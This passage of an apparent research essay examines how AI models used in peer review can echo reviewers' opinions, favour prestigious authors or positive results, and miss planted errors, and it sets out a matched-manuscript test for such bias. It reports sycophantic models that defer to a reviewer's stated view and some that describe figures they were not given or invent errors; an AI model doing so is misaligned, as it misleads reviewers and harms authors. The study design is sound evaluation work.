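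The ratio is above 1 whenever *d* + *c*/*b* is above 1. The weight *w* affects how far the ratio is from 1, but not which side of 1 it falls on. A model with no leaning of its own can therefore strengthen the bias only if it exaggerates the reviewer's opinion, so that *d* is greater than 1. This could easily happen, for example when a reviewer with a mild reservation types that the paper is weak and the model responds with a case for rejection. If *d* were 1.5 and the model had no gap of its own, the ratio would be 1.25.

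The formula also implies that the same model can reduce one reviewer's gap and increase another's. A model that copies half the reviewer's gap and adds 0.3 points of its own would reduce a gap of 1.4 points to 1.2, a ratio of about 0.86. It would increase a nearly impartial reviewer's gap from 0.3 points to 0.375, a ratio of 1.25. The second reviewer has the larger ratio but still the smaller gap, so anyone reporting a ratio should also report the gap in points.

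### Mistaking a copy for a second opinion

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer's scores are no more biased than before, but it doesn't measure how sure the reviewer is. Suppose a reviewer is 75% confident that a paper's conclusion is wrong, and a model agrees. The reviewer treats this agreement as independent evidence, three times as likely if the conclusion is wrong as if it is right. The odds that it is wrong then go from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1, and the reviewer's confidence rises to 90%. If the model would have agreed whether the conclusion was right or wrong, its agreement is not evidence, and the reviewer should have stayed at 75%.

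These figures are also illustrative. The mistake, which might be called false corroboration, is to count the model's agreement as independent support when the reviewer's own statement produced it. If a reviewer asked three times and treated each reply as fresh evidence of the same strength, the error would build up and leave them almost 99% sure.

If a model defers to the reviewer only some of the time, its agreement is still weak evidence that the reviewer is right. For example, if it agrees 90% of the time when the reviewer is right and 70% of the time when the reviewer is wrong, its agreement justifies raising our confidence that the reviewer is right from 75% to only about 79%.

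Excess confidence can affect a decision even if the reviewer's score stays the same. The reviewer may dismiss a good rebuttal or refuse to change their mind in discussion. At conferences that ask reviewers to rate their confidence, an area chair may give the review more weight. An editor, like the reviewer, can mistake the model's four paragraphs for four independent reasons to reject the paper.

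*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that an agreeable assistant can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from what they are shown. In the paper's model, a user tells an assistant a hypothesis and asks for more data. An unbiased assistant would give examples of how the world works, which would bring the user closer to the truth, but an agreeable one gives examples of what would happen if the hypothesis were true. Averaged over many users, those examples are exactly what their existing beliefs predict, so the group learns nothing, even though each user grows surer of the hypothesis they started with.

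They then tested the idea on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but it is easy to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, people stated their guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 showed them more examples.

| How the assistant behaved | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
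|---|---|---|
| No instructions about which examples to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Showed examples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Showed examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

An assistant given no instructions about examples had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The confirming assistant was told to show only examples that fit the true rule, so it could mislead people just by which examples it chose. A list of accurate criticisms could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

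Solving a five-minute number puzzle is very different from reviewing a manuscript in one's own field. Reviewers have more knowledge, but they also have firmer beliefs and perhaps a reputation to defend. In addition, 16.1% of the random-numbers group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group, which makes the comparison of confidence less certain. The experiment is good evidence that choosing evidence that agrees with people can raise their confidence without improving their accuracy, but it can't show how large the effect would be in peer review.

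### How a model could dilute the bias

The same evidence also suggests that a deferential model could still be less biased than the person using it. According to the formula, a model with no leaning of its own narrows the gap whenever it copies less than the full gap. When given a task, the flagship models that Botas and colleagues tested moved 17% to 70% as far as the user did. If those figures carried over to reviewing, and reviewers gave the model half the weight, the amplification ratio would be about 0.59 to 0.85.

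Models also resist some kinds of pressure. In Balani and Panda's experiment, none of the 120 responses about the confounded study drew the wrong conclusion, whatever the user asked for, although the tone was much harsher when the user wanted criticism. The data had a definite problem, which seems to have made any other conclusion hard to defend. A model can also correct the user while doing what it is asked. When a request for a public health sign included an exaggerated number, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a more accurate figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration. A model could likewise write up a reviewer's objection and add that the paper answers it in an appendix.

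In the puzzle experiment, random examples, chosen without regard to the person's guess, helped most. People who saw them found the rule five times as often as those who used the assistant without special instructions, and about twice as often as those whose assistant tried to contradict them. A model that assessed a paper before receiving the reviewer's opinion could offer similarly independent information.

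A reviewer can learn more from a deferential model's disagreement than from its agreement. Take the model that agrees 90% of the time when the reviewer is right and 70% of the time when the reviewer is wrong. It disagrees 10% and 30% of the time, respectively. A reviewer who was 75% confident should therefore drop to 50% if the model disagrees, but rise by only about four points if it agrees.

Diluting the reviewers' bias with a model's scores helps only if the model can tell good papers from bad ones. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared human reviews of 1,000 conference papers with 11,000 reviews from five models, and found that the models' ratings were higher and varied less. Suppose reviewers score good papers 3 points above poor ones, with a bias of 1.4 points against unwelcome findings. Averaging their scores with those of a model that gives every paper the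 same score would halve the bias to 0.7, but it would also halve the gap between good and poor papers to 1.5, so an unwelcome finding would hurt a paper just as much relative to its quality. If the model were unbiased and separated good papers from poor ones as well as the reviewers did, averaging would still halve the bias but keep the full 3-point gap.

Żurawicki and colleagues found that some models agree with human reviewers much more than others do. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human reviewers scored 0.34 on ICLR papers, GPT-5 scored 0.36 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.14. GPT-5's ratings therefore seem about as informative as a typical reviewer's, at least when no reviewer has given it an opinion first. But the agreement could partly reflect shared biases, so the score doesn't establish that GPT-5 was impartial.

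The argument for dilution also depends on reviewers giving weight to a model that disagrees with them. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, put more trust in the models that gave them, and thought those models less biased. Reviewers might therefore give an independent model less weight in the cases where it could correct them. If the weight fell from 0.5 to 0.1, an independent and unbiased model would give a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

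## Checking what the model favors without being told

A model can favor some findings even when a reviewer gives it only the manuscript. In the formula for the amplification ratio, this preference is *c*, the score gap the model adds on its own. If *c* is large, keeping reviewers' opinions out of the request won't remove the bias. Searches found no experiment that measured *c* for findings that match or contradict a belief. The available evidence concerns related preferences, such as those for positive results, particular topics and well-known authors.

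### Learning from a literature short of failures

Models learn about science largely from published papers, which mostly report positive results. Lee cites Fanelli's survey of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share with positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Scheel and colleagues' comparison suggests that much of this high share comes from selection. They found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but in 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome.

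Lee argues that a model trained on the scientific literature learns that most experiments succeed, and that it may then miss flaws because it has seen few failures. Researchers have measured the skew in the literature, but both of Lee's claims about models are hypotheses. To test the first, Lee proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. If Lee is right, the models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed. A second experiment would add records of related trials to the prompt, and Lee expects predictions to get worse if those records include only successes. The nearest existing evidence comes from chemistry, where Toniato and colleagues improved a model's predictions by training it on failed reactions as well as successful ones, but predicting a reaction is a very different task from judging a manuscript.

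The expectation of success would affect reviews only if it also lowered the scores of papers that report failure. The earlier Bayesian example shows how it could, since a reader who is confident in a hypothesis has reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. If a model's confidence came from a literature that left out failures, the model would discount the study far more than the full record justified.

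The argument is open to doubt because models' training text also includes a great deal of criticism of publication bias, and later training changes their behavior further. When Balani and Panda gave a model a neutral request to summarize an invented study that had enough data and found no effect, it drew the right conclusion every time. That was only one model and one study, but it is some evidence that models can recognize a sound null result.

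### When the result or the topic changes

Searches found only one test that gave a model papers with different results without also giving it an opinion about them. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote two abstracts about whether coffee affects walking speed. One reported a *p*-value of 0.05001 and failed to reject the null hypothesis, and the other reported 0.04999 and rejected it. The results fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, but the evidence is practically the same. The model picked the abstract with the significant result as the greater scientific contribution.

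This looks like positive-outcome bias, but the evidence comes from a single pair of abstracts and a model from 2023. The description is also inconsistent about whether the number of participants differed. The test can't show confirmatory bias, because nobody established what effect the model would predict coffee to have.

Newer models seem to undervalue papers about failures. *LLM-REVal* paired papers on the risks, biases and limitations of AI models with papers proposing new methods that human reviewers had given the same score. The first group scored 0.48 points lower with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.31 lower with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a ten-point scale. The researchers chose this kind of paper because it kept scoring badly in their own simulation, so the gap may be smaller in a fresh sample. The penalty also isn't evidence of how models treat null results, because researchers who look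 for a flaw in a model and find one have a positive result.

The same three models scored papers written by other models 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human papers on the same topics. People who judged the 15 pairs where the models favored the AI paper most preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. Because the researchers chose these pairs for their large gaps, the percentages exaggerate how often people and models disagree across all pairs.

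Preferences between topics are harder to interpret, since one field's papers may really be better than another's. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing two models. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give high scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and low scores to articles involving surveys, patients and students. Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to articles about machine learning. The models disagree about the relative quality of the topics, so at least one is biased, but the comparison can't show which.

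Evidence on whether models prefer conventional work is indirect. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that finance papers that a model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years. The predictive information came from the model's judgments of correctness and exposition, not from its judgments of originality or significance. Such a model might not penalize unconventional papers, but it would be little help in identifying the good ones among them.

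### How models test their own guesses

A model may also show bias in what it chooses to check. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths gave to people. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and guesses the rule. It then proposes three more numbers, learns whether they fit, and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds.

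Suppose the model sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the rule is "even numbers", when it is really "increasing numbers". If it tests 8, 10, 12, the answer is yes and the wrong guess survives. If it tests 3, 5, 7, which should fail if its guess is right, the answer is also yes and the guess is refuted. Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the number of tests that didn't fit the model's current guess, divided by the number that did. A lower ratio means more bias.

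They tested 11 set-ups, with 80 games each. These covered eight models, three of which ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. All 11 favored tests that agreed with the current guess. The ratio of tests that went against the guess to tests that agreed with it ran from 0.14 to 0.72, so 12% to 42% of tests went against it. In Wason's original study, the ratio averaged 1.79 among people whose first announced answer was right and 0.24 among those whose first answer was wrong.

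The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" told the model to take a property of its last three numbers and propose three with the opposite property. "Dual goal" asked it to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and a second rule covering everything the first one excluded. Averaging the published results by type of model gives the following rates of success:

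| Instruction | Games solved, thinking mode (6 set-ups) | Games solved, no thinking mode (5 set-ups) |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 42% | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual goal | 57% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but that figure fits only the models in thinking mode. The others gained a little from one instruction and did worse with the other. Thinking mode did not remove the bias by itself. When the researchers turned it on for Qwen3-32B, the model solved more games (41% instead of 33%), but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

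Training could partly replace the instructions. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on records of games they had played under the "think in opposites" instruction. Both models then did better even when they weren't given the instruction, including on a different puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model also became better at correcting itself in mathematics, solving 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition after up to five retries, compared with 33% before training. The larger model's gains in mathematics were not statistically significant.

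A model with this habit might form a good first impression of a manuscript and then check only the points likely to support it. Nobody has tested this, and the comparison with peer review is loose because the model in the puzzle was testing its own guess rather than a belief it shared with a scientific field. A test that agrees with a guess can also be a good choice, because it can refute a guess that is too broad. Such tests were less useful in these games than they might be elsewhere, because the hidden rules were mostly broader than the models' guesses.

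### What audits of author identity found

Audits that change only a paper's author provide the most thorough evidence that something other than its content affects scores. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, attributed to invented authors at two famous universities or two little-known ones nearby. The model acted as an editor in some requests and a reviewer in others, and produced 402,500 responses.

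Affiliation with a little-known university lowered the quality score by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but this increase was barely significant. These effects are much smaller than the drops of 0.59 and 0.85 points that Wang, Liu and colleagues found on a ten-point scale. But the articles had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were close enough to rejection for a small penalty to change the decision.

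Before the experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles from their text. The published versions were too recent to be in its training data, but earlier drafts or press coverage could have been in it. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognizing the articles. A venue therefore can't rely on removing authors' names from a manuscript to prevent the model from identifying them.

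In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested nine older models on 252 ICLR papers, changing the author's university between one of eight highly ranked institutions and one of eight lower-ranked ones. Most comparisons were ties. For accepted papers, though, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher score to the version with the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons, and to the version with the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of the papers the conference had rejected when they listed a highly ranked university, and 17.5% when they listed a lower-ranked one.

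For seven of the models, the researchers could also see the probability of each possible score, and they used these probabilities to calculate an average score. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave both universities the same whole-number score in 94.2% of comparisons, but its average score favored the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. An editor who saw only the whole numbers would have thought the model almost neutral. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences, many of which could be trivial.

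Not every audit finds an effect. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that author identity made minimal difference to its models' reviews, although the models inflated scores and described figures they had not been given.

These preferences are not confirmatory bias. A preference for Harvard, for example, raises the score of a Harvard paper whether its findings support or contradict the prevailing view, so by itself it does not change the gap between the two. It could widen the gap if researchers at famous universities more often reported findings that fit the prevailing view, but the audits didn't examine that. The audits do show that a model can score identical science differently because of information irrelevant to the methods. To test whether the direction of a result has the same effect, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the author fixed,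 and would need to know whether the model already favored the hypothesis.

### Generous models and harsh ones

Models also differ greatly in how favorably they review papers overall. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, in the versions the human reviewers saw.

| Reviewer | Average score | Accepted papers' average minus rejected papers' |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 1.53 |
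| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 0.09 |

All three models rated the papers too highly, but GPT-5 still ranked them in roughly the same order as the human reviewers did. A conference could correct GPT-5's scores by subtracting a couple of points, but this wouldn't fix the other two models' scores, which were almost the same for good and bad papers.

At a cardiology journal, a model was severe instead. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, all 41 AI reviews recommended major revision (59%) or rejection (41%), never acceptance or minor revision. Human reviewers of the same manuscripts recommended major revision or rejection in about 86% of cases, so the model wasn't much harsher than they were.

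These two studies used different instructions and fields, so we can't tell from them how much of the contrast comes from the models. The earlier experiment on hedging gives a better comparison because six models scored the same papers. Their average scores for the original versions ranged from under 4 to just over 8 out of 10. If a conference let reviewers choose their own model, a paper's score would depend a lot on which model its reviewers happened to choose.

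A model's instructions also affect how reliable its objections are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted how often models raised false objections to papers in which the researchers had planted no errors. A structured set of instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false objections to machine learning papers from 12 to 9, but it also cut the total number of objections from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, a panel judged 67% of mathematical objections to machine learning papers to be false, compared with 3% of general criticisms.

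### Why a shared leaning matters more

A committee can tolerate biased reviewers if their biases cancel out. Suppose two reviewers score papers that support a hypothesis 1.4 points above papers that contradict it, and two others do the reverse. Their average shows no gap. Now suppose all four consult a model whose scores don't depend on their opinions but are 0.7 points higher for supporting papers, and each reviewer averages the model's score with their own. The committee's average then favors supporting papers by 0.35 points.

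| Reviewers | Gap without the model | Gap with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two who believe the hypothesis | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Two who reject it | −1.4 | −0.35 |
| Average of all four | 0 | 0.35 |

Every reviewer has become less biased, with amplification ratios of 0.75 and 0.25, yet the committee now has a bias it didn't have before. Anyone who measured only individual reviewers would conclude that the model had helped.

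The same problem affects random errors. If *n* reviewers have equally large errors and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) times that of one reviewer. Averaging four reviewers with uncorrelated errors cuts the error in half. If *r* is 0.5, averaging four reviewers reduces the error only to 79% of one reviewer's, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 71%.

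Nobody has measured *r* for AI reviewers' errors. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores agreed with each other much more than with human scores, but some of that agreement comes from real differences in quality that the models recognized.

They also compared the text of all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, using software that converts each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference is small, though highly statistically significant because there were so many pairs to compare. If the similarities have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

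The difference was much larger in their simulation, where AI reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882 and human reviews 0.811. Real reviewers use different models and instructions, and some add their own notes, which probably makes their AI reviews less alike. The comparison group at ICLR also included reviews that people wrote with AI help, so the true difference may be larger than 0.019.

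Similar wording doesn't prove that two reviewers made the same criticism. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) therefore had a model list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews, measured as a share of the shorter list, rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. Two reviews that detection software had flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having a model polish or rewrite older human reviews raised the overlap by less than one point, so a shared writing style explains only part of that difference.

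Gusev doesn't claim that AI use caused the increase. Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and the software flagged about 40% of human reviews that a model had only polished. Overlap isn't always bad either, since two reviewers can both be right about the same flaw. The drop in the number of different problems reviewers find is more worrying. A third review added an average of 6.12 criticisms that the first two hadn't made in 2026, and 5.46 in 2027.

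## Running a controlled test on the model alone

Before any reviewer uses a model, an editor can measure how much it defers to a reviewer's expectations and which results it favors on its own. The test extends Mahoney's experiment. The model reviews versions of a paper that report opposite results but contain the same planted error, and in some requests the reviewer first mentions which result they expect. A deferential model will find the error less often when the paper reports the result the reviewer expected.

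A human reviewer who received both versions would notice the difference between them, but a model that reads each version in a new session, with any memory feature turned off, can't compare them. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, used a similar design to test whether an author's statement about using AI affects a paper's score. They obtained 23,652 reviews of 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 for about $1,380, or 5.8 cents a review. At that price, most of the effort goes into preparing and checking the manuscripts.

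### Choosing the manuscripts

A model that read a paper during training may remember how the study came out. It could then distrust the reversed version, and the testers would mistake memory for bias. The safest material is a manuscript written for the test, because neither version reports a real result. Unpublished manuscripts also work if their authors agree.

Researchers who need many papers usually select them by date, to avoid papers the model saw in training. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used preprints from one day in April 2026 and one day in July, both later than the training data of every model in the study. Leysen and colleagues used submissions that were still under review. A recent date doesn't help if the model can search the web, so testers should turn search off.

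To look for leaks, testers can show the model only the title and introduction and ask for details it couldn't infer, such as the exact size of the effect. Asking which way the result went is a poor check, because a model trained on the field's literature will often guess correctly.

If the test uses real manuscripts, about half should have originally reported negative results. If all of them originally reported positive results, every negative version would be an edited one, and the effects of clumsy editing would look like a bias against negative results.

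### Making the matched versions

In an invented study, a school district randomly assigns 40 classes to regular homework or to none, then tests the pupils after a year. The author hypothesizes that homework helps. In the positive version, the homework classes score 4 points higher than the others, and in the negative version they score 4 points lower. As in Mahoney's experiment, the effect is the same size in both versions, which keeps positive-outcome bias out of the comparison.

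Mahoney's method of swapping labels also works here. The testers exchange the names of the two groups in the table and the figure and leave the numbers unchanged. They also need an abstract and a discussion to fit each result, and these can differ in more than direction. If the author writes that the study "shows" a benefit in one version but "may have found" harm in the other, the models' bias against hedging will look like a preference for one result. The safest course is to match the two discussions sentence by sentence, changing only the direction of the result.

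Automated similarity scores are a weak check on this work. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared their rewritten papers with the originals, the heavily hedged versions scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but had the lowest score for factual agreement. An ordinary file comparison is more useful because it lists every line that differs, so testers can justify each change. Leysen and colleagues limited the differences by replacing only the text of one section. They also left out 10 of the 160 papers they had sampled, because their longest replacement statement wouldn't have fitted without shifting the rest of the page.

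Testers can easily leave part of the original in an edited version, such as a figure caption that still reports a gain, which gives that version a second error. They can't count on the model to expose it, because neither of the two older models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* detected any error that reversed a trend.

The set of manuscripts should also include some hypotheses that most of the field believes and some that it doubts. In separate sessions, testers can ask the model to estimate how likely each hypothesis is to be true. If the model reviews the positive version more leniently whatever the hypothesis, it probably favors results that confirm what an author set out to show. If it is more lenient toward whichever version fits its own estimate, this looks more like confirmatory bias.

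### Planting the same error in both

The error has to be equally damaging whichever way the result went. In the homework study, the district assigned whole classes, so the analysis should account for similarities between pupils in the same class. Treating every pupil as a separate case overstates the precision of the result, whether homework seems to help or to harm. Having the weakest pupils drop out of the homework classes would be a bad choice of error. It would raise those classes' average, which would undermine the positive result but not the negative one, so a fair reviewer would object more strongly to the positive version.

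Planting one error per copy gives the cleanest test. Benchmarks often use more, and *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) puts well over ten into each of its 220 papers. This provides plenty of data for ranking models, but a model that has already listed six problems may stop before it reaches the one that matters. Each copy should also go to the model by itself. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), a model recovered 50% of planted errors when it read single documents and 2.8% when it read large batches, where it also reported absurd insertions that nobody had planted.

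The difficulty of the error needs the most care. If a model finds the error every time or never, its detection rate cannot reveal bias. The best choice is an error that the model finds about half the time when the reviewer has expressed no view. Testers can look for one in a pilot with other manuscripts.

### How often models find planted errors

Published benchmarks show how much that target depends on the model.

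| Test | Material | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamroun | 200 journal articles, one flaw in each | 17.0% | 60.5% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | 15 preprints, 177 errors | under 3% | 70.6% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | 15 preprints, 180 errors | 1.7% | 81.1% |
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers, 100 errors | 30% | 71% |

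The largest of these tests by number of papers is Hamroun's *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (October 2026). Hamroun added one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, to each of 200 articles published that year in 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models then reviewed the altered articles. The best model missed about two in five of the flaws, and the worst missed more than four in five.

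The same models also reviewed the unaltered articles, and 75.6% of those reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun takes this as a sign that the models can't recognize sound work, though only a rough one, because a published article can still have serious faults. But one model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another did so for all of them. An editor can't use a recommendation that never varies to tell which papers contain a flaw.

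In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the lowest detection rates came from two small models that their developers had trained specifically on reviews. Large general-purpose models also differed widely. When given a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detection rates also varied by kind of error. The highest rate was 91.1% for errors in numbers but 46.7% for misrepresented citations, the latter achieved by a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers. Most systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. An error that is moderately difficult for one model may therefore be almost impossible for another to detect, so a test that compares several models needs errors of several kinds and severities.

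Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that one system often caught errors that another missed. The best system found 71 of 100 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. An omission is therefore a risky choice for a test of bias, because a model that misses it in every version of the paper will seem impartial.

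These results improve on those of an early experiment described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and models found seven of the errors. Faulty reasoning may be harder to spot than a wrong number. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) altered the reasoning in papers and concluded that automatic reviewers fail to notice such faults.

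Human reviewers are a modest standard of comparison because each one misses most of the problems in a paper. The orthopedic reviewers in Emerson's trial found between 8% and 17% of the planted errors, depending on the version of the manuscript. In *PRISM* (2026), which used flaws already present in papers, one AI system identified 64% of the critical flaws, while individual human reviews identified 31%. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one conference reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that a much larger pool of reviewers would raise.

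These benchmarks measure how well models find errors, but none reversed a paper's result or gave the model a reviewer's belief about the hypothesis. The test of bias measures whether the ability to find errors depends on the result.

### Adding the reviewer's stated view

Testers give the model both versions of each paper under three conditions: the reviewer gives no view, expects a positive result, or expects a negative one. Testing every paper in all six combinations, known as a factorial design, lets them measure the effect of the result, the effect of the reviewer's view, and how far one effect depends on the other.

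The reviewer's remark should express a belief about homework, for example that the reviewer has usually seen it raise scores, and should not mention the manuscript. A remark that the paper looks weak is a verdict, and a model that follows it may be carrying out an instruction. The remarks for the two expectations should match in length and strength, and testers should use several wordings of each. Leysen and colleagues used only one statement for each level of AI use, and acknowledge that the models may have reacted to the wording as much as to the level.

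They also included a check worth copying. One of their statements claimed that AI had written the entire paper, and they expected any model that received such an extreme claim to react. All six models gave lower ratings on average. In a test of deference, a direct order to recommend rejection would serve as the same check. If even that order changes nothing, the remark probably isn't reaching the model.

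### Having people check the versions

People should check the manuscripts before the model reviews any of them. *Tampered ML* (2026) offers a useful procedure for checking the planted error. Its checkers see two designs for the same experiment, one with a flaw added, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. If informed people can't tell which design is better, a model that misses the flaw hasn't necessarily done badly.

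A test of bias also needs people to compare the positive and negative versions. These checkers should confirm that both versions read like plausible papers and differ only in the result and the wording that has to follow from it. Then they should rate how damaging the planted error is in each version. The checkers will have their own opinions about homework, so testers should recruit some who expect it to help and some who don't. If each group rates the error as worse in the version that contradicts its expectation, the checkers are probably biased. If both groups rate it as worse in the same version, the error does more damage to that version and the testers need a different error.

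### Fixing the prompts and scoring in advance

The wording of the request can change how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, asking the models to verify the paper's claims raised their detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a 978-line set of instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate on astrophysics papers from 11.9% to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. The request can also change the scores a model gives. According to *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), giving models examples from past reviews and telling them to score lower brought their average score closer to the human average, but made their ranking of the papers less similar to the human ranking.

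Someone who tried ten prompts and reported the one with the smallest gap would understate the bias, perhaps without meaning to. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier work in which routine choices in setting up a model produced spurious statistical effects or hid real ones. Testers can avoid this by writing down the prompts, model version, settings and analysis before the first real run, and by using the prompt that reviewers will use. They can then check the result with a few other reasonable prompts, since a gap that appears with only one wording is suspect. Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran this check in preliminary experiments, and the direction and significance of their effects stayed the same.

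The scoring rule also needs to be specific. In the homework study, the model should get credit for objecting that the analysis ignores the classes, but not for a general complaint about the statistics. Testers should also record the methodology score, the recommendation and the number of other objections, but choose one main measure in advance. If they tested six models separately at the usual 5% threshold, and none was biased, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. Leysen and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a set of comparisons to 5% or less.

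The plan should also cover missing answers. Google's safety filter blocked all of Gemini 4 Argon's reviews of three of Leysen's papers because of an image in the files. If a model refuses one version of a paper, all versions of that paper should be excluded, because dropping only one would break the matching between versions.

### A worked example

Suppose the test produces these invented results.

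| Reviewer's stated view | Error found in positive version | Error found in negative version | Gap (negative minus positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 56% | +4 points |
| Expects a positive result | 40% | 65% | +25 points |
| Expects a negative result | 62% | 45% | −17 points |

The gap changes sign with the reviewer's view. Half the difference between the last two gaps measures deference: (25 − (−17)) ÷ 2 = 21 points. This equals the average detection rate in papers that contradict the stated view (63.5%) minus the average rate in papers that match it (42.5%).

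The average of the two gaps, (25 − 17) ÷ 2 = 4 points, is the effect of result direction alone. On average, the model finds the error slightly more often in negative papers. The reviewer's opposite expectations cancel out in this average, so it should be close to the gap when the reviewer gives no view, which is also 4 points here. A large difference between the two might mean that one of the reviewer's remarks was more forceful than the other.

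Someone who compared only the totals across both versions would miss the model's deference to the reviewer. In total, the model finds 52.5% of the errors when the reviewer expects a positive result and 53.5% when the reviewer expects a negative one.

The row with no stated view helps show whether reviewers go easy on welcome papers or are extra hard on unwelcome ones, which Mahoney's accidental error left open. In this example, the model does both. Compared with that row, detection falls by 12 and 11 points when the result matches the stated view, and rises by 10 and 9 points when it doesn't.

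The same arithmetic works for methodology scores, where half the difference between the two gaps estimates the part of the model's gap that comes from the reviewer (*db* in the earlier formula), and their average estimates the model's own leaning (*c*). Separating *d* from *b*, and learning how much weight reviewers give the model, requires testing reviewers as well.

### How many papers the test needs

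The power of a test is the chance that it will produce a statistically significant result if the gap is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With different papers in each group and a 5% threshold, the number of papers per group is roughly:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. A gap as large as Mahoney's, 25% against 71.4%, requires about 15 papers per group, or around 20 with Fisher's exact test. A gap of 50% against 60% requires about 385 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of papers needed.

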